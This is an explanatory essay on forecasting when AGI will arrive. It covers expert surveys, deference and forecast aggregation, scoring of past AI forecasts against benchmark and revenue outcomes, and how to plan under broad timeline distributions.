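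Surveyors can also ask for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, or for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the event's definition stays the same.

A forecaster who defers to AI researchers therefore still has to choose which of their answers to adopt. Adamczewski avoided the choice by giving both questions equal weight in the 2023 data, which produced a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Respondents still disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

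AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey to people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Its researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, and the HLMI date had moved earlier by five years in the previous round alone, so the same people might well give an earlier date today. That is only a guess, since experts in LEAP's Wave 8 gave dates later than 2042 when they answered a different question in spring 2026.

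### Three people with the same evidence

Better-informed forecasters also disagree. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

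Kokotajlo and Cotra both forecast from effective compute, but Kokotajlo thought AGI required a few factors of ten less. He also thought AGI would more likely than not arrive while companies could still scale up quickly by buying more of the available chips. Cotra thought it would probably come later, once growth depended on building more chip factories. She had also expected the AI products of 2023 to appear in 2021, and took the delay as a sign that getting things to work is slow. Oliver Habryka, who hosted their dialogue, judged that the disagreements about chips and products explained some of the gap between their forecasts, but probably not most of it.

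Erdil's disagreement was mainly about how much to trust the model. He gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's extension of Cotra's report captured all or most of what mattered. If it did, he said he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

Erdil gives half the weight to Cotra's model and half to a fallback. Half of Cotra's 50% is 25%, so his view implies at least a 25% chance by 2036. Suppose Cotra's curve reached 85% by 2063. Half of that is 42.5%, and a fallback of 15% for 2063 would add the 7.5 points needed to reach Erdil's 50%. The 27 years between their medians could therefore arise without any disagreement about chips, algorithms or benchmarks.

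All three have changed their forecasts since the dialogue. Ord reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo's distribution had shifted later and Erdil's earlier. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work had become 2045, while Kokotajlo's for TED-AI was 2030. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 years to 15, though these milestones differ slightly. Kokotajlo has since moved earlier again with the November update, and Cotra's remarks in 2026 also suggest earlier dates.

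### The case for modesty

The physician and researcher Gregory Lewis made a well-known case for heavy deference in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Suppose Adam gives a claim 80%, Beatrice gives it 40%, and the two are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning. At least one of them has gone wrong, and neither can tell which. Adam can't settle it by finding his own reasons more convincing, because Beatrice finds hers more convincing too. A stranger who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say the same. By the same reasoning, Adam's own opinion would count for a tenth if he had nine such colleagues, and for less if they knew more than he did.

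Ord makes a similar argument about AGI. A forecaster who gives a narrow range of years has to believe that informed people whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be better judges of the question, although between equals the other person is the better judge half the time. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Erdil used betting to defend partial deference. The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by some date and costs 20 cents, and a bettor thinks the chance is 60%. The formula gives a stake of (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or half of the bettor's money. Cautious gamblers stake only half of what the formula gives, because their estimate may be wrong. Here that would be a quarter of their money, which is the full Kelly stake for someone who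 believed the chance was 40%, halfway between the bettor's estimate and the market's. Halving the stake is therefore the same as deferring halfway to the market. Erdil gave little weight to real markets in this case, because he thought it hard to say what prices would look like if investors expected AGI soon.

Lewis doesn't ask people to give up their own opinions, because they can hold both a credence "by my lights", based on their own judgment, and a credence "all things considered", which also takes account of what others believe. Someone can keep developing an unpopular idea, since it may turn out to be important, while betting with the majority.

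A commenter on the essay added a step that is useful for anyone with a formal model. The forecaster described earlier has a model that gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035, and doubts about the model lower that to 47.5%. If two equally good forecasters say 20% and 40%, averaging their forecasts with the 47.5% gives about 36%. The 60% is the model's output, the 47.5% is the forecaster's own judgement, and the 36% is the probability the forecaster should bet on if Lewis is right.

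### Who counts as a peer?

Giving forecasts equal weight makes sense only if the forecasters are equally reliable, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI that would show whether they are. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Beatrice's lack of a record gives Adam no reason to prefer his own view, because he has no record either. Lewis's argument therefore holds as long as Adam really can't tell which of them is more reliable.

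Lewis's critics, as he summarized them, think that experts in a fair number of fields are bad enough at finding the truth for a careful outsider to do better, and that the outsider can tell which fields these are. One commenter thought that few people correct for common biases, and that doing so isn't very hard. Lewis wanted to see a record of such outsiders being right. He credited the community around Yudkowsky, who takes the less modest view, with one big win, on AI, and little else. That win makes it awkward to apply his argument to AGI. Still, a group can be right early that AI matters and wrong about when AGI will arrive, as Yudkowsky's refusal to name a date suggests.

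Cotra decided how much to defer to particular people by looking at how their past disagreements with her had turned out. In the 2023 dialogue, she gave most weight to a colleague who had been right most often when the two of them disagreed, but she adjusted for his tendency to overestimate how aggressively companies would invest. She also thought Kokotajlo had been closer than she was in 2020 about how advanced AI would be built and how fast it would progress. However, she thought he sometimes assumed something was only a few years away because he could see how it would be done. Her method uses evidence that equal weighting ignores, though it depends on her being a fair judge of arguments she took part in.

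Forecasts from people at the leading companies are hard to weigh because these people see systems that nobody outside has used, but their employers profit from high expectations. Murphy and colleagues found that most expert forecasts on the LEAP panel fell short of what the companies' leaders predict. Ignoring everyone with a stake would have excluded the staff who reported an acceleration at Anthropic before METR measured one. But staff have also put their own speed-up as high as 12x in votes, which is a reason not to accept every statement from the companies.

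Large numbers of experts are also worth less than they seem, because people who read the same papers and watch the same product launches make the same mistakes. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, for example, and the HLMI date moved 13 years. If all opinions are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then *n* opinions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

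*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, ten opinions are worth 2.7 independent ones. LEAP's 339 experts are worth 3.31, and the 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey are worth 3.33. More respondents could not raise the total above 3.34, but one equally accurate forecaster whose errors were independent of theirs would add a whole opinion. A forecaster should therefore not weight surveys by their size.

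Disagreement among experts is informative too. Murphy and colleagues found that it accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. A forecaster who adopts the panel's median but ignores the spread around it will be much more confident than the panel's forecasts as a whole justify.

### Deference cascades

Deferring to others works best when they have not already deferred to one another. In an earlier example, a forecaster counted a colleague's view twice because another colleague had already averaged it in. The distortion grows in longer chains, an effect called a deference cascade.

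Suppose ten forecasters publish in turn. The first publishes their private view, and each later one publishes a mixture of their private view and the average of the numbers already published. A reader then averages all ten published numbers. The last column assumes that the ten private views are equally accurate and have independent errors.

| Weight each gives to earlier numbers | First forecaster's share of the reader's average | Independent opinions the ten are worth |
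|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 35% | 5.7 |
| 80% | 67% | 2.1 |

Suppose ten forecasters publish in turn, and the first thinks AGI has an 80% chance while the other nine think 30%. If they all publish their own views, a reader who averages the forecasts gets 35%, as they should. If each later forecaster instead moves halfway toward the average of the forecasts already published, the reader gets 48%. If each moves 80% of the way, the reader gets 64%, so the group appears to find AGI likely although nine of its ten members don't.

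Real forecasters influence one another in similar ways. Kokotajlo and Alexander have both moved their numbers partly out of respect for Lifland, so someone who averages the three is counting parts of Lifland's opinion three times. A reader of Lewis's essay compared the problem to herding among pollsters, who adjust their results towards other polls and so make the polling average less accurate.

Deference that helps an individual forecaster can hurt the group. Another commenter simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own observation with the average guess so far. More deference made the crowd slower to reach the true weight. But unless the others deferred by more than about 78%, each person did best by copying the average. The commenter had not published the simulation and warned that the results depended on its assumptions. If the result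 is roughly right, forecasters who care about their own accuracy have a reason to copy the average, but doing so gives others no new information.

Some forecasters publish numbers close to their own unadjusted view. One of them, commenting on Ord's essay, said they do this to avoid deference cascades. Deferring makes this forecaster's distribution a bit wider and its median later, but it also raises the probability they give to AGI very soon. The commenter admitted that their views before and after deferring are not fully separate, because their "own" view already comes from talking to many people.

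If a forecaster publishes only the probability they reached before adjusting for others' views, a reader may plan a career around a number the forecaster wouldn't bet on. Publishing both the unadjusted and adjusted figures, with labels, solves this. One of Lewis's commenters wanted both wherever possible, and worried that calls for modesty would lead people to publish only the adjusted one.

### Averaging 99% and 10%

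A forecaster can combine opinions in several ways, and the results can differ widely. If one source gives AGI a 99% chance by some date and another gives 10%, the arithmetic mean is 54.5%.

The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(99 × 1/9) = √11, or about 3.32. Odds of 3.32 to 1 are a probability of 3.32/4.32, or about 77%.

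For rival models, the right average is the ordinary one, with each model weighted by its chance of being right, because this is the rule for model uncertainty. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of being right. If the 10% model is right, there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive by the date. The overall chance of no AGI by then is therefore at least 45%. A forecast of 77% for AGI leaves only 23% for no AGI, which contradicts the forecaster's 50% trust in the 10% model.

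Unlike rival hypotheses, Adam and Beatrice may both be partly right, since each may know something the other doesn't. If they started from the same prior and had entirely separate evidence, a third person should add up the evidence from both. With a prior of 50%, this means multiplying their odds, so 99% and 10% combine to odds of 11 to 1, or about 92%. Taking the geometric average of the odds is more cautious because it gives each person's evidence half its full strength.

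The argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose one source gives AGI a 99% chance and another gives it 10%, and then everybody learns something that doubles the odds. The geometric mean gives 87% whether the sources update before or after a reader combines them. The arithmetic mean gives 59% if they update before and 71% if the reader updates after. If the sources are rival models, a weighted average can stay consistent, because the evidence also changes how much weight each model deserves. The news was more likely under the 99% model, so that model's weight rises from 50% to 64%, and the weighted average is 71% in either order. The inconsistency arises when a reader keeps giving two people equal weight regardless of the evidence.

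The argument against taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds is that the result depends on how the question divides up time. Suppose Adam gives AGI an 85% chance before 2030, 5% between 2030 and 2040, and 10% later or never, while Beatrice gives 1%, 19% and 80%. Their chances of AGI by 2040 are 90% and 20%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 60%. If a reader instead takes the geometric mean of their probabilities for each of the three periods and scales the results to add up to 100%, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 40%. The arithmetic mean gives 55% either way. This matters for AGI because the forecast is a whole curve over time, so someone has to choose the periods.

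The geometric mean also gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If the more confident source moves from 99% to 99.99%, the arithmetic mean rises from 54.5% to 55%, while the geometric mean rises from 77% to 97%. This is appropriate if the source has evidence a hundred times stronger. If the source is overconfident, one person's error dominates the combined forecast. A source who says 100% moves the geometric mean to 100%, whatever nonzero probabilities the others give.

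Forecasters who combine several views must also choose whether to average probabilities or dates. The three medians from the 2023 dialogue average 19 years, which gives 2042. Ord suggested that people could do much worse than mix the three forecasters' distributions, which means averaging their probabilities for each year. If Kokotajlo's curve had reached 75% by 2036, Cotra's 50% and Erdil's 25%, the mixture would reach 50% in 2036, six years before the average of the dates. The gap arises because Erdil's late median makes the average date much later, but his forecast can lower the average probability of an early date only by a limited amount.

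Averaging forecasts that agree leaves the answer unchanged, which can be wrong. If two forecasters who started at 50% both reach 80% from the same evidence, a third person should also say 80%. If they used entirely separate evidence, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. Most AGI forecasters study the same benchmarks and read one another's work, so 80% is probably closer. But if one forecaster relied on a company's internal data and the other on the supply of chips, there would be grounds for a combined forecast above 80%.

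## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Anyone combining forecasts would like to give more weight to forecasters who have been right before. Nobody has a track record on AGI, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and mathematical discoveries, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

Older forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'.

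Forecasts of narrower milestones did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers dated 32 milestones, and concludes that overall they got the pace "just right", though an accurate average can hide large errors in both directions. Earlier analyses of AI questions on Metaculus found that the forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average across all subjects. A later analysis, published by Open Philanthropy, looked for a consistent bias and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

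### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the four AI questions.

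| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

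Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal but still did not beat the trend rule. The Institute cautions that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favour simple rules. Even so, forecasters should have a reason for departing from a trend.

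### Todd's eighteen months

Benjamin Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and later joined the LEAP panel, so his own forecasts were among those he scored. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

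The table compares some of the forecasts with the outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon is METR's measure at 80% success.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Public: 50% by 2030. Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
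| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above most of the panel | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5 hours. Public: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

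The FrontierMath forecast was the least accurate. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030, and it passed that level more than three years early. The revenue forecast was also much too low. *AI 2027*, which most people read as an extreme scenario, has the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

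The experts' time-horizon forecasts implied slower growth than Lifland's estimate of the trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would take 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months. Lifland had just cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, and at that pace the horizon would reach about 5.5 hours by then. The longer-range forecast implied even slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but doubling every seven months would produce one in September 2027.

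On that question the superforecasters said 2028, two years earlier than the experts, and the public said 2037. The ranking of the groups in Todd's article can therefore change. Superforecasters lagged behind the experts badly in 2022 and somewhat in 2025, but by spring 2026 they had caught up or moved ahead, at least on time horizons.

Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months would take six to 18. That is a small error for a benchmark score, but the same factor of three could turn a leader's three-year forecast for AGI into nine years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades well-known predictions, gives a harsher assessment. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as misses, including Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would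 be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong, and it counts a forecast that comes true late as a miss.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a better-designed test that covers a single year. In a survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Everyone answered the same questions in advance, so nobody could choose which forecasts to count once the results were known. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

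These forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

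The last column shows how often the truth fell inside the ranges that respondents said had an 80% chance of containing it.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
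| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The size and direction of the errors varied by benchmark. The median respondent was almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some who guessed low on Cybench had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what they thought companies would publish as well as what models could do.

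The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the final result partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered before the announcement ended up about 30% below the final result, and people who answered afterwards about 10% above it, so the median fell between them. The Epoch AI reviewer also overreacted to o3, and thought in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December.

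The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. People who expected AI to transform the world within 15 years still underestimated how fast revenue would grow, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

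Averaged over the five benchmarks, the 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time. This is limited evidence of excellent calibration, because all the respondents were judged against the same five outcomes. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found his readers overconfident when he asked them for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer to questions about AI in 2027. On the share of human contestants that AI would beat in a programming contest, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened, even though a range of 0 to 100% was certain to contain the answer.

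Some of the outcomes are uncertain. Epoch AI first put the OSWorld result at 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, and the test's developers had rewritten most of its tasks in July. OpenAI reported the 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was 18.7%, so a forecast's measured accuracy can change by several points depending on who ran the test.

### The 2054 median

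The largest known forecasting miss is in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054.

OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, using thousands of AI agents that worked in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is also a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*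 (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both problems among those that AI helped to resolve this year. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

If the researchers thought success equally likely each year, their median of 2054, an even chance over 29 years, implies about a 2.4% chance a year, or about 5% over the two years it took. Things with a 5% chance do happen, so this miss alone would not prove that their judgement was bad. But Todd, forecasting after August 2025, also gave a low chance of success by December 2027, at 7%. He had thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

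The LEAP panel came closer, with a median of 60% by 2040, or about 6% a year by the same steady-rate reasoning. Its question was also easier, because AI needed only to "substantially assist" with the solution. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected a result this soon. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". But there are so many public predictions about AI that somebody was likely to be right about almost any outcome.

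In the same survey, the median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Both dates could be right, since human mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades and equally good machines might fail too. But cheap machines can work in enormous numbers, so it is hard to see why they would need 12 more years. The researchers probably answered each question without checking it against the other.

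Some warning signs appeared during 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists an Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude found in July, and results on ten more open problems that OpenAI announced soon after. Someone who revised their forecast after each of these would have been much less surprised in September than someone who kept the 2024 forecast.

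### What a hedge costs

Several of these errors look like excessive caution, but judging whether the caution was a mistake requires a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

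The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, where lower is better. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The 30% forecast accounts for almost two-thirds of the total.

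Suppose a forecaster's model gives an event 90%, and the forecaster is considering saying 75% to be safe. If the event happens, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.01 for 90% and 0.0625 for 75%, so hedging worsens the score by about 0.05. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.81 and 0.5625, so hedging improves the score by about 0.25. The possible improvement is 4.7 times the possible loss, so hedging gives a better expected score if the event is less than 4.7 times as likely to happen as not. This corresponds to a probability below 82.5%, the midpoint between 75% and 90%.

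| True chance of the event | Expected score for saying 90% | Expected score for saying 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.088 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.113 |
| 82.5% | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 75% | 0.210 | 0.188 |
| 60% | 0.330 | 0.263 |

The expected score is lowest, and so best, when the forecaster states the true chance, and it rises by the square of the distance from it. Someone who believes 90% but says 75% to seem modest should expect a worse score. Hedging helps only if it brings the forecast closer to the truth. If the model gives 90% and the fallback forecast is 40%, the rule for model uncertainty gives 75% to someone with 70% trust in the model, and 82.5% to someone with 85% trust. Above 85% trust, saying 90% has a better expected score than saying 75%.

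Todd hedged differently. When he made his early forecasts, AI capabilities had started improving faster, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he put many of his numbers about halfway between the old trend and the faster one. The faster trend continued, so he underestimated progress.

On Epoch AI's capability index, the old trend implied a gain of 12 points over two years and the new one 28. A forecast of 20 would be off by 8 points either way, while a forecast of 28 would be exactly right or off by 16. By expected squared error, 20 is the better forecast unless the faster trend has more than a 75% chance of lasting. If Todd thought in early 2025 that it had about an even chance, the halfway forecast was the right one, and the outcome doesn't change that.

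He did identify a real mistake, which was giving too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again. A midpoint between the old trend and the new one allows only for progress slower than the new trend. If he had given a 25% chance to the old trend, 50% to the new one, and 25% to a further speed-up that would add 40 points, he would have allowed for error in both directions. His average forecast would then have been 27 points, almost the same as extending the new trend.

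His other mistake was to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. On a steady exponential, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. This holds only for low scores, since doubling can't continue all the way to 100%, but scores on many benchmarks are low when forecasters first see them. He says that his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors at the end of 2025.

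The Brier score separates small probabilities poorly, which matters for anyone giving AGI a small chance by an early date. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, though the experts thought it nearly four times as likely. A logarithmic score separates them more clearly because it depends on how many times the probability must double to reach 100%, which is 5.4 for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that happens.

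### From milestones to AGI

These results are less evidence than their number suggests, because the milestones moved together. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. By the formula for correlated opinions, five errors with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3 independent ones. The time horizon, the coding scores and the maths results in 2026 also rose during the same 18 months, probably for the same reasons. Someone who forecast that the faster trend would continue was right about nearly every milestone, but would have been wrong about nearly all of them if the trend had faded.

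Benchmarks may also fail to measure the distance to AGI. RE-Bench consists of tidy research tasks with quick feedback, unlike real projects with millions of lines of code. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's time horizons cover only software tasks and that the best-known version requires only 50% success. The LEAP questions used the 80% version, so his second objection matters less for those forecasts. Naam's finding that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly is a more direct reason for doubt.

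Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks will rise slowly. Others expect benchmarks to rise fast but think they mean little, and Epoch AI names Erdil as an example. Benchmark results so far have counted against only the first group. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines better than people at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was likewise unrelated to how dangerous they thought the century would be. Someone's accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks is therefore a poor reason to adopt their date for AGI.

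Economic effects have so far been about as small as most people expected. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he counts that among the forecasts that held up. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Their absence so far fits both the view that AI will spread slowly, like electricity, and the view that large effects will begin only when AI can replace workers outright. AI revenue has beaten even the forecasts of people who expected AGI soon, which fits neither view well.

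Long-range forecasts can turn out to be inconsistent before any outcome is known. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares participants' answers to related questions in the 2022 tournament. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072. The wording of the questions must have affected some of their answers.

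The next direct test comes in 2030, when the tournament resolves a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, though only five experts answered. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

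## Should the answer be one number, a distribution or a range?

The Brier score is calculated from one probability for each question. A forecast of when AGI will arrive contains a probability for every year, but people usually reduce this to a single date.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that a single date leaves out most of what forecasters believe. His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 but an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks most people who hear "four years" understand something like three to five, and feel entitled to complain that the prediction failed once the named year arrives.

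A single date is also a poor basis for planning. On Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's curve, TED-AI is more likely to arrive in the next American presidential term than in any other, but the chance is only 35%, so anyone who planned for that term alone would probably be wrong. Ord imagines a policymaker who comes to understand the curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when TED-AI will arrive. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and that it would fit his own forecast too.

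A wide spread of possible dates doesn't justify picking a convenient one. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Governments can't wait for the uncertainty to resolve, because it will probably last until events are under way, when only crude responses are possible.

### A book that takes five years

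Ord used to think transformative AI was too close for him to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, counting planning, writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it. But he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

Suppose the book is worth 100 points if it has its effect before transformative AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. Its author could instead write a short report, worth 50 points, that has its effect immediately. The choice depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. For a book begun in January 2026, Kokotajlo's curve puts that chance at about 46%, which is 28% for the current term plus half of the next term's 35%.

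| What the author believes | Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value of the book | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's distribution | 20% | 80 | 50 |
| Kokotajlo's distribution, early 2026 | 46% | 54 | 50 |
| AI will arrive in 2030 (Kokotajlo's median) | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| AI will arrive in 2038 (Ord's median) | 0% | 100 | 50 |

Someone who uses Kokotajlo's whole distribution would narrowly decide to write the book, while someone who plans around his median would decide not to. The result is sensitive to new evidence. In November 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A book begun now would then be worth at most 65 points at the lower figure and 35 at the higher one, and the chance of arrival between 2028 and 2031 would reduce its value further.

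Some slow projects are worth far more than twice as much as the quick alternative. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival.

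Plans for a late arrival also have to suit a different world. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies, the American president and the main AI methods may all have changed, and China will have had 13 years under American chip export limits to build its own chip industry. Ord therefore puts less value on plans that depend on who is in charge today. He also advises against public statements that would discredit the people who made them if nothing dramatic happened for a decade.

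### Extra weight for early dates

Ord agrees that early dates deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify. Few people now work on AI safety and governance, so each one can do more than they could later, and in some cases he thinks this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He would like governments and academics to prepare much more for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

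One commenter on the essay accepted broad distributions but thought most people in the field should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter argued that fewer people are working on the problem now, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous, so there is more to gain from preventing harm. The commenter also argued that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present, and that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early.

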